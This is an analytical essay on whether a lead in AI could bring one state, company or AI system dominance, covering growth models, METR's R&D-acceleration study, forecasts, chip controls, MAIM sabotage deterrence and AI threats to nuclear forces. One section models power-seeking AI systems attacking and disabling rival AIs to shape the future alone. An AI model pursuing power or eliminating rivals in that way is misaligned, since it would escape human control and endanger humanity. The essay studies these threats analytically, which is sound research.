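At a steady growth rate, a leader that is 1.4 times as capable as its rival today will still be 1.4 times as capable in ten years. This ratio rises only if growth speeds up, because the leader then reaches each faster stage first. In an example from Bostrom, quoted by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, after which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. The project then needs only three more months to reach superintelligence, meaning AI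 far beyond human ability. If it starts six months before its rival, it reaches superintelligence in month 12, while the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15.

### Outgrowing the world without a war

The research group Forethought applies similar reasoning to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can use its output to build more machines, but it cannot quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, a country could produce labour too, and larger economies would grow faster. In Forethought's formula, an economy that starts at size *Y* reaches *Y*/(1 − *kYt*) after time *t*. If *k* = 0.01 and two economies start at 2 and 1, they reach 4 and 1.3 after 25 years, 10 and 1.7 after 40 years, and 100 and 2 after 49 years. With ordinary exponential growth, the first would still be twice the size of the second.

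The formula can hold only until physical limits slow growth, because it gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50. Forethought also concedes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world, because countries that trade extensively grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies together already have. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would bring the United States to about 70%.

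A single company might also try to turn a lead in AI into dominance. Forethought imagines one that acquires $1 trillion of robots and other physical capital and has nine months before its rivals catch up in AI. If the capital doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. If it doubled once a year, which was Forethought's estimate for the period just after AI matches humans, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. Forethought now considers faster doubling more plausible, because a company might improve its AI far beyond human level before it starts to build more capital.

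### How soon AI will do AI research

Both routes begin with the automation of AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how far this had gone at Anthropic. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

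If capability had been doubling every year, doubling the pace of progress would make a developer with a six-month lead 2 times as capable as its rival, instead of 1.4 times. For the same lead to make it 64 times as capable, progress would have to be twelve times as fast as it was originally. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold for automated research, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

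Forecasts of what comes next differ by more than a decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade, but explained a change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Two weeks later, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind compared their expectations in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the view of Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

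| Forecaster | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months; as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027; over 50% for AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Christiano | One chance in three of AI able to overthrow the government within a year, if development does not slow down |
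| Erdil | About 20% for AI better than any human expert before 2029; median of 2040 for full automation |

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether software improvements can sustain the acceleration without many more chips. Better AI would use existing chips and data more efficiently, which would produce still better AI. Erdil thinks there is a 10% to 20% chance that, within three years, this loop compresses roughly ten years of progress into six months. Kokotajlo thinks the chance is over 50%. If capability otherwise doubled every year, a project that went through such a burst six months before its rival would be ten doublings ahead, a factor of about 1,000.

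In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) uses the example of mathematics, where AI has solved hundreds of open problems without showing much ability to pose deep new ones. Patel argues that this weakness should matter less in AI research, because companies care far more about whether a method improves models than about the theory behind it. But AI research also involves choosing projects and interpreting unclear results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. Patel also acknowledges that current models are less productive because they learn poorly.

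The four forecasts concern different events, so averaging them would make no sense. Still, even Erdil's 20% is high enough that a government should plan for that outcome.

### Why followers stay close

Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, and Forethought considers this the best objection to its argument. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on an answer. The announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Rivals can also train on the outputs of any model a company sells access to, and take apart the chips and robots they buy.

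A country that leads in AI would also need other countries' workers, factories and raw materials. If American AI directs workers in German factories, the robots they build will be in Germany. Several American companies would compete for such business, so a government that wanted its economy to outgrow the rest of the world's would have to stop its companies from making these profitable deals.

A comment on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, replies that leaks and spying would fall sharply once AI replaced human researchers, because no person would then know the important secrets. This would protect unreleased methods more than products, which customers can study.

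Among public models, no developer had a decisive lead in November 2026. Hong reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 shared the top of Epoch's index of AI capability. The leading developers are all American, so their near tie is weak evidence of how far the United States is ahead of China. But the near tie makes it harder for the United States to keep its methods secret, because each company wants to sell what it has before the others do.

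Rivals cannot copy computing power the way they can copy methods, and most of it has gone to the United States. Forethought thinks that if anyone outgrows the rest of the world, it will most likely be a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends existing controls on chip exports.

The United States took a step in that direction on 19 November 2026 with a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been renting Nvidia chips abroad without importing them. Moonshot AI, the developer of the leading open-weight model, expects that losing this access entirely would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in The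 Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

If each release brought the same improvement, Moonshot would advance at half its present speed and fall another six months behind every year. After one year, its lag would grow from three months to nine. If capability doubled yearly, American models would then be 1.7 times as capable as Moonshot's, which is useful but far from dominance. If it doubled monthly, they would be about 500 times as capable. Chip controls can therefore preserve a lead, but they bring dominance only if AI progress becomes much faster. They may have less effect than Moonshot fears, because the government can grant licences and some Chinese companies already train on Chinese chips.

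Limits on chips and energy also slow the leader, since software that improves itself still needs hardware to run on. Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, cites these limits, along with diminishing returns to intelligence and narrow gaps between competitors, as reasons to expect several powerful AI systems instead of one. Adoption takes time as well. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, observe that AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its test scores.

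### What nuclear weapons leave of an advantage

Even a large lead in industry and conventional weapons may not let a state conquer a nuclear-armed rival. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon gives the example of North Korea. Its population is 7% of the United States' and 2% of China's, and its economy is tiny by comparison. Yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion, and far stronger American forces have not stopped it from developing nuclear weapons. Fearon compares conflicts between great powers before the nuclear age to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. He likens nuclear crises to auctions in which states bid by accepting a risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state that cares more about the outcome can win.

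To escape this, an AI leader would have to destroy a rival's arsenal in one strike or block almost every warhead, and Fearon thinks neither is likely. A better weapon design also doesn't change what an army can do until factories have built the weapon, troops have trained with it, and people with conflicting interests have made thousands of decisions about it. Rivals can use that time to respond.

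Fearon's argument is strong against conquest, but it leaves two gaps. First, only nine states have nuclear weapons, so an AI leader might dominate most of the rest, and Fearon accepts that better targeting could help a state seize contested territory. Second, nuclear weapons cannot stop a rival's economy from outgrowing their owner's. A nuclear power with 1% of world output would be safe from invasion but would have little influence over trade, technology or the use of space. A government that foresees such a decline might consider attacking the leader's AI projects while it still can.

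### Whether one AI would prevent others

The rivals might also be AI systems that seek power. Such a system would have a reason to stop others from growing strong enough to interfere with its plans. If at least one power-seeking AI exists, how likely is it that a single one will end up shaping the future? Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein call this question the polarity problem.

In their basic model, the first system attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence. The attack permanently disables the second system unless its defence is ready. Only one system survives if

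attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose the leading system needs 30 days to prepare an attack and a rival needs 20 days to prepare a defence. A rival that starts 5 days late is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that starts 15 days late is not ready until day 35, after the attack. Even a near tie therefore doesn't guarantee that more than one system survives. If a rival were 93 days behind, any attack that took less than three months to prepare would succeed, because it would be ready before the rival began its defence.

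Development time makes no difference in this model, because both systems take equally long to develop. Bostrom thought that the speed and shape of this transition mattered a great deal. The disagreement comes from the model's simplifying assumption that an attack's success doesn't depend on how much stronger the attacker is. If relative strength matters, the growth rate matters too.

An AI that weighs its chances might not attack a rival. If it values victory at 1, leaving the rival alone at 0.6 and a failed attack at 0, attacking is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 60%. If a failed attack is worth 0.5, because the attacker loses little, a chance above 20% is enough. Several AI systems are therefore more likely to survive when a failed attack brings retaliation or the loss of trade. Uncertainty about who is ahead has a similar effect, because a system that may be behind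 has more reason to defend itself. Having more rivals also makes total victory less likely. An attacker with an independent 80% chance against each of five rivals has only a 33% chance of defeating them all. Tools that automatically find and repair software flaws would make defence faster.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that a multipolar outcome would be safer for humanity. If each AI had a one-in-ten chance of sharing human values, a lone survivor would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large population would, and those AIs could act on humanity's behalf. People might also keep some influence as members of coalitions, as small states do.

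How well this works depends on how many friendly systems people need. With ten survivors whose values are independent of one another, the chance of at least one friendly system is 65%, of at least two 26%, and of at least three 7%. If people need three friendly systems, they are better off with the lone survivor. The systems' values may also be correlated, because developers use similar training methods. If all ten systems have the same flaw, having ten is no safer than having one.

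Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also die in long wars between AI systems. This danger matters most if developers are good at making AI friendly. If each system has a 90% chance of being friendly, a lone surviving system carries a 10% risk of being unfriendly, so a multipolar world is worse if its wars carry more than about a 10% risk of catastrophe.

The comparison changes if the AI systems obey their owners. A single surviving system would then make one government or company dominant, and nobody outside it would have the power to resist if it abused its position.

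## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

A state that expects a rival state's AI project to leave it permanently weak has a reason to attack the project while it still can. Political scientists call this a preventive attack, as distinct from a preemptive attack, which is a strike against an enemy that seems about to strike first.

### Why a state might strike first

War destroys things that both sides value, so there is usually some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), James Fearon argued that one reason states fail to reach such a settlement is the commitment problem, in which one side cannot credibly promise to keep the deal later. A rising state can offer its rival generous terms today, but nothing will stop it from demanding more once it is stronger. Robert Powell added in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) that the size and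 speed of the shift in power matter. The danger is greatest when the declining state would lose more from the shift, before it could next react, than a war would destroy.

Suppose states A and B each hold 0.5 of the power between them. A has an AI project that would leave B with only 0.1 if it succeeded. B can destroy the project and keep its half, but the attack and its consequences would cost B 0.2, leaving it with 0.3. If *p* is the chance that A's project succeeds, waiting is worth

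0.1*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.4*p*.

Striking pays when 0.3 is more than this, so *p* must be above one half.

| Chance that A's project succeeds | B's payoff from waiting | B's payoff from striking |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 60% | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.30 |

B's decision depends on what B believes about the project. If new intelligence raises B's estimate from 40% to 60%, B switches from waiting to attacking, even if A has done nothing new.

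When A has a 90% chance of success, it would like to persuade B not to strike. It could promise to leave B with 0.4 after succeeding, which would raise B's value of waiting to 0.41 and still give A more than it has now. But once A has succeeded it can take 0.9, so B has no reason to believe the promise. A guarantee that A could not withdraw would solve the problem. If B were sure of keeping at least 0.3 whatever happened, striking would never be better than waiting. Fearon's view that a nuclear arsenal protects even a weak state from conquest therefore implies less pressure for preventive war between nuclear powers.

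The strike may also fail. It helps B only if A's project would have succeeded and the strike stops it, so if the strike works with probability *q*, B should attack only when *p* × *q* is above one half. With a strike that works 60% of the time, B should attack only if it thinks A's chance of success is above 83%. If the strike works less than half the time, attacking is never worthwhile.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that push states towards such attacks. The newsletter Import AI read the revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as implying that war becomes more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. It pointed out that explaining to officials how much AI could change the world might therefore make them more willing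 to attack. A government's decision could also depend on which forecaster it believes. If a sudden burst of AI progress were sure to bring dominance, a government with B's payoffs would wait if it accepted Erdil's estimate of the chance of such a burst and strike if it accepted Kokotajlo's.

### The proposal for mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival AI project that aims at dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that a rival that controlled a superintelligence could dominate other states, and that if the rival lost control of it, everyone could die.

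The threats escalate from espionage, which a state uses to learn what its rivals are building, to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

MAIM works mainly by denial, which means convincing a state that its project will fail. In the example, success would raise A's share of power from 0.5 to 0.9. If the project had an 80% chance of success without interference, and sabotage would stop it three times out of four, A's chance of success would fall to 20% and its expected gain would be 0.08. If the sabotage also did 0.1 of damage, A would do better not to try. But if sabotage worked only one time in four, A's expected gain would be 0.24, and A would go ahead despite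 the damage.

This deterrence is stable only if rivals can see projects well enough to judge them and are able to stop them. States must also know roughly which activities would provoke sabotage, and must keep their responses in proportion to the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues compare leaving AI facilities open to attack with the 1972 limits on missile defences, and openness about projects with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and states to distinguish dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services.

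The proposal is partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. States might sabotage each other's projects without anyone recommending it, and the policy might still be unwise. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, criticises the proposal mainly as a prediction.

### What a rival can see

A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project must know what the rival is doing, and AI projects are hard to judge from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, describes two kinds of error. American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips and infer that it was rushing to build superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a new model design that mattered more than the number of chips. Chips and data centres are relatively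 easy to count, but better algorithms can make the count misleading. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025.

Even fairly good intelligence may be too inaccurate to act on. Suppose one in ten of a rival's large AI projects would bring dominance if left alone. Spies recognise nine in ten of these, but also raise false alarms over two in ten of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they raise 9 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only one alarm in three is correct, which is too few to justify B's strike. For more than half of the alarms to be correct, the spies would have to misjudge fewer than one in ten harmless projects.

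Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think rivals can already see a good deal, because the most advanced projects need enormous data centres and most AI companies have weak security. Another possible reply is based on the ladder. A covert operation that lowers B's payoff by only 0.05 and works half the time is worthwhile even when the alarm is right one time in three, since it saves B 0.067 on average. B can therefore wait for stronger evidence before using attacks that would lower its payoff more.

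But this also means states would sabotage many harmless projects, and the victims might not treat the attacks as minor. Spying carries a similar risk, because spying to check on a rival looks much like spying to steal its methods. The AI Frontiers commentary adds that a state might spread false information about its own progress to avoid sabotage.

Inspections would reduce these errors, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. David Abecassis calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. He argues that a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it could see only with the inspections it is demanding. Hendrycks and Khoja think states can begin with espionage and add inspections later. That solves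 the problem only if espionage is good enough to make the first threats credible, which is the point in dispute.

### Where to draw the line

Most AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. A state could advance a little at a time without ever giving its rivals a clear moment to act, a tactic called salami slicing. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing a definite line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems develops the next generation of AI entirely by itself. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

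MIRI objects that this line comes almost too late. A state whose AI can already do all the research may need little more time to reach a decisive strategic advantage, and Abecassis thinks a recursion might take only days or weeks. An earlier line would be hard to place, because training a model to write software also makes it better at AI research. Foreign governments would have to judge a model's capabilities from a distance, when even its developers cannot reliably predict them and may increase them considerably after its main training ends.

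Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough to intervene. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested where that line is. If talks don't make the line clear, the first mild act of sabotage can do so.

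Vague threats can deter an act that everyone recognises, such as shutting down a power grid, but a gradual change is harder to deter. If AI does a steadily growing share of the research at a company such as Anthropic, rivals may disagree for months about whether the company has crossed the line that would trigger sabotage, and sabotage could matter most during those months.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than the abilities of an unreleased model, and rivals would have more time to respond to a violation. But the same chips run ordinary commercial AI, so states would have to accept limits on useful AI years before anyone could be sure it was dangerous.

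### Whether sabotage would stop a project

A developer can recover from sabotage by restarting a failed training run from an earlier saved version, rebuilding a damaged data centre, or moving the work elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that new methods may allow developers to spread training over many sites, and that a determined government could put computers underground. In the war games about advanced AI that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed progress on both sides, but he had not yet seen it stop progress.

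The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised a similar objection in a commentary on the proposal. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, according to Mazarr's summary in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They also noted that a state might reach superintelligence before its rivals could strike, and then use it to prevent the attack.

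Hendrycks and Khoja think that hiding or protecting projects is harder than these critics suppose. The largest data centres are hard to put underground because they are so big and give off so much heat, and states could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take time and money that a state in a race would rather spend on research. They think a state that did it anyway would show its rivals that it meant to seek dominance, which would help those rivals decide what to do next.

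Protected data centres are weak evidence that a state wants dominance. The state might instead fear criminals, terrorists or a war over something else, and its rivals would see the same construction work in either case.

However, delaying a rival's project may be more useful than the critics allow. MAIM is meant to stop any one state from having superintelligence alone. If China were three months behind the United States and sabotage set the American project back by six, China would have time to catch up. Stealing the American model would have a similar effect. But only a state with a strong AI programme of its own could benefit in this way. A state with a weak programme, such as Russia, would gain only a few months before facing the same danger. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves warn that such a state might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work.

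If delay is not enough to discourage a project, the attacker can threaten punishment, meaning damage that would outweigh the benefits of even a successful project. MIRI considers this the more dangerous kind of deterrence. When the prize is world dominance, the punishment would have to be very severe, and the attacker would move from threatening computers to threatening things whose loss could start a war.

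### Whether sabotage would start a war

Hendrycks and Khoja cite America's threat of nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks as evidence that vague threats work. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the same threat could equally stop China from sabotaging American AI. China's leaders might rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, in which case the United States would have little reason to fear sabotage.

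*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives further reasons to doubt that states would go to war over AI. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and a government seems unlikely to attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that appears harmless. Yet the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. A government might take a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI improving itself very quickly. It might also be more willing to attack AI facilities if it were already at war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

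RAND's critics worry most about mistakes. They expect each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and they fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The AI Frontiers commentary describes how each side might attack because it expected the other to attack first. Schelling described the same reinforcing fear in 1960, though about bombers rather than data centres.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states would face these dangers anyway, and that MAIM limits them by giving each side milder responses and a reason to talk. They also reject the charge that sabotage is aggression. In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and attitudes to sabotage will change once governments understand what is at stake.

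Attitudes to attacking data centres have already begun to change, though not because of MAIM. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks showed that data centres can become military targets and that a state without a leading AI programme can hit them. They provide little evidence about whether a threat of sabotage would restrain an AI project, because Iran was already in a conflict and hit sites in third countries, neither of which hosted a project close to achieving dominance. An attack on the American or Chinese mainland would carry a much greater risk of nuclear war.

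Preventive strikes are also part of the American debate. The policy analyst Stokes argued in 2026 that if China made a surprise breakthrough and came close to human-level general AI first, the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before the system was complete. Stokes called this extreme and wanted the government to weigh the risk of escalation. Chinese planners who read such proposals could reasonably decide to hide or protect their data centres, which would make American intelligence less reliable.

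### How far the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made this work and ask whether AI sabotage shares them.

| Feature of nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney on AI sabotage |
|---|---|
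| A clear act that triggers a response | Missing, because AI progress is gradual |
| Warning that the act is under way | Missing, because projects may be hidden or hard to judge |
| Certainty about who did it | Missing, because attackers can disguise themselves |
| Forces that survive a first strike | Unclear |
| Retaliation that is almost sure to work | Unclear, because AI projects may survive or recover |
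| Weapons that stay under control | Unclear, because advanced AI may not |
| A shared understanding of the rules | Not yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that much of this list applies the wrong standard to MAIM. Mutual destruction deters through retaliation, whereas sabotage stops the project itself. A state that expects to lose its project has a reason to hold back even if it will never know who attacked. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and want it to last only until states can reach a verifiable agreement.

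The reply is right about attribution and about surviving a first strike. But a state still needs clear warning and effective sabotage, especially when it must act before the danger arrives. Iran is also an imperfect comparison because it had no nuclear weapons to use in retaliation against the United States.

Mazarr's more fundamental criticism is that MAIM depends on each side being able to strike first successfully, whereas in the Cold War a secure second-strike capability kept the peace by making a first strike pointless. MAIM tries to achieve arms-race stability by sacrificing some crisis stability. This might be a good trade if dangerous projects were rare and obvious, but it would be a bad one if both states had projects close to the point that would provoke sabotage, because each would then have a reason to attack first.

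### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes the opposite policy, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also gather better intelligence, keep up in AI, and disperse and protect its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes making the AI industry more resilient without slowing American progress.

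Protected data centres would make B's strike less likely to work. If the strike's chance of success fell below one half, B would have no reason to attack at the costs assumed above, however alarmed it was. But B would also lose its means of stopping A, and would keep only 0.1 if A's project then succeeded.

The choice between the two policies therefore depends largely on how suddenly power could shift. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, and thinks turning discoveries into practical advantages will often take years. In that case, no single step would harm a rival as much as a war would, and each side could respond before the next one. The promises would also be easier to keep, because neither side would be giving up its only chance to avoid defeat. If a recursion could instead produce superintelligence within months,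 resilience would protect the project that other states most needed to stop.

Both policies allow for cooperation. *Against racing to AGI* says carefully designed deterrence could help cooperation, since both can influence whether an opponent decides to race. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and doubt that wary states would accept limits on AI without a way to stop violators.

### When a worse disaster deters nobody

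So far, B has feared only that A's project would succeed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race in which the AI may also go wrong and ruin both states. In this model, the prospect of a sufficiently terrible disaster makes the states less likely to hold back.

Two states can deploy a powerful AI system worth *V*. Deploying it costs *I*. The system is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes a disaster that costs each state *D*. The state that deploys first, the leader, gets the whole prize except for a share *S* that goes to the follower. The two payoffs are:

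- leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from the disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a state is better off leading. Leading is better whenever (1 − 2*S*)π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the system has an even chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, the prize is worth 60 and the follower gets nothing. Leading is then better than following, as it would be for any prize above 20.

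| Cost of the disaster to each state | Prize needed for the leader to break even | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 15 | −5 |
| 100 | 120 | −30 | −50 |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | −480 | −500 |

In the last two rows, a state expects to lose by deploying but to lose even more by following. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". When the loss from the disaster is 100, the region runs from 20 to 120. A worse disaster widens the region, because the break-even prize rises while the threshold for deploying first stays at 20.

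This result comes from the assumption that the leader and follower suffer the same disaster with the same probability. Waiting does not make the disaster less likely, because the rival deploys instead, at the same moment and with an equally risky system. If waiting sometimes meant that nobody deployed, the size of the disaster would matter again. Suppose the rival deploys only 80% of the time when a state waits, and otherwise both states keep what they have. To justify deploying, the prize must then exceed 40 if the disaster would cause a loss of 100, and 220 if it would cause a loss of 1,000. With a prize of 60, the state deploys in the first case and waits in the second.

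This explains why other models give a more hopeful answer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, greater danger makes restraint easier because slowing down reduces the hazard. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that shared catastrophic risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan argues that an earlier model of this kind describes the choice before a race begins, whereas once the race is under way each state assumes its rival will accelerate. Whether the suicide region exists therefore depends on whether a rival would respond to restraint. If it would, a government that treated Tan's assumption as fact would create an avoidable danger.

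The result also changes if the states are not equally careful. If a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 45%, it becomes more eager to deploy as the potential disaster gets worse. If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, the state deploys for any prize above 10. If the loss would be more than 200, it would deploy even a worthless system to keep its rival from going first. Two states that each believe they are the more careful one will both race harder. A state that believed its rival was safer would hold back.

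Tan proposes changing the payoffs. In the example where a disaster costs 100, guaranteeing the follower about 45% of the prize would remove the suicide region. Making the leader liable for twice that cost if its system proved unsafe would also remove it, though Tan concedes that nobody could post enough collateral to cover global ruin. Monitoring would ease tension early in a race by showing each state that its rival was far from finishing, but near the end it could lead a state to rush by showing that it was about to lose.

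In Tan's model, states can only lead or follow, but real states could also use sabotage. With a prize of 60 and a disaster that means a loss of 100, leading is worth −30 and following −50. A state that could reliably stop its rival's project, and then wait until its own system was safe, would do better than either as long as it lost less than 30 from the sabotage. If the disaster meant a loss of 1,000, the state could accept losing up to 480. Both states would therefore still race if the disaster were worse, but they would be more willing to attack each other's projects, even at the risk of war.

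## Effects on nuclear deterrence and on the speed of military reactions

Fearon's case against conquest by a state with better AI holds only if enough of the weaker state's nuclear weapons would survive an attack. Advanced AI could help a state find, disable or intercept its rival's nuclear forces. It could also leave leaders less time to think, because automated systems on each side may react to the other's within seconds.

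### How AI could expose nuclear forces

An attacker can try to escape retaliation by destroying the enemy's weapons before launch, cutting the enemy's leaders off from their forces, or shooting down the missiles the enemy fires back.

Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks survive mainly because the enemy does not know where they are. AI could combine sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted signals far faster than human analysts. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a moderate number of radar satellites could watch most plausible hiding areas for mobile missiles almost continuously.

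Gaps in surveillance matter because launchers move. If a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of its last known position. If each warhead destroys launchers within 4 kilometres, covering that area takes at least 25 warheads. An attacker that could follow the launcher and redirect a warhead in flight would need only one.

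Cyberattacks could target the nuclear chain of command. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) cites estimates that more than 200 ground, space and airborne systems support American control of nuclear weapons. That gives hackers many places to look for flaws. But to stop a launch order, they would have to block every route it could travel, because one working route would be enough to deliver it.

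Missile defences are most useful to a state that has already struck first, because a system that could never stop 100 missiles might stop the five that survived the strike. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could produce such defences along with better detection. The same research could also make missiles accurate enough for a strike that kills fewer civilians, which leaders might find easier to order.

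### Why an attacker needs near certainty

AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* points out that the attacker has to succeed at all of its tasks at once. One of them is to prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires back on sensor evidence before any warhead has landed. Destroying mobile missiles is very demanding even on its own. If the defender has 100 of them and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is only about 37%.

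| Chance of destroying each missile on the ground | Chance of intercepting each survivor | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95% | 80% | 1 | 37% |
| 99% | 80% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 80% | 0.02 | 98% |

In the third row, the attacker still has almost a one-in-five chance of losing at least one city. In a real attack, the launchers' chances of survival would not be independent, because a flaw in their radios might reveal all of them and good decoys might save dozens. The attacker would therefore mainly doubt whether its whole method works, which it could not fully test without starting the war.

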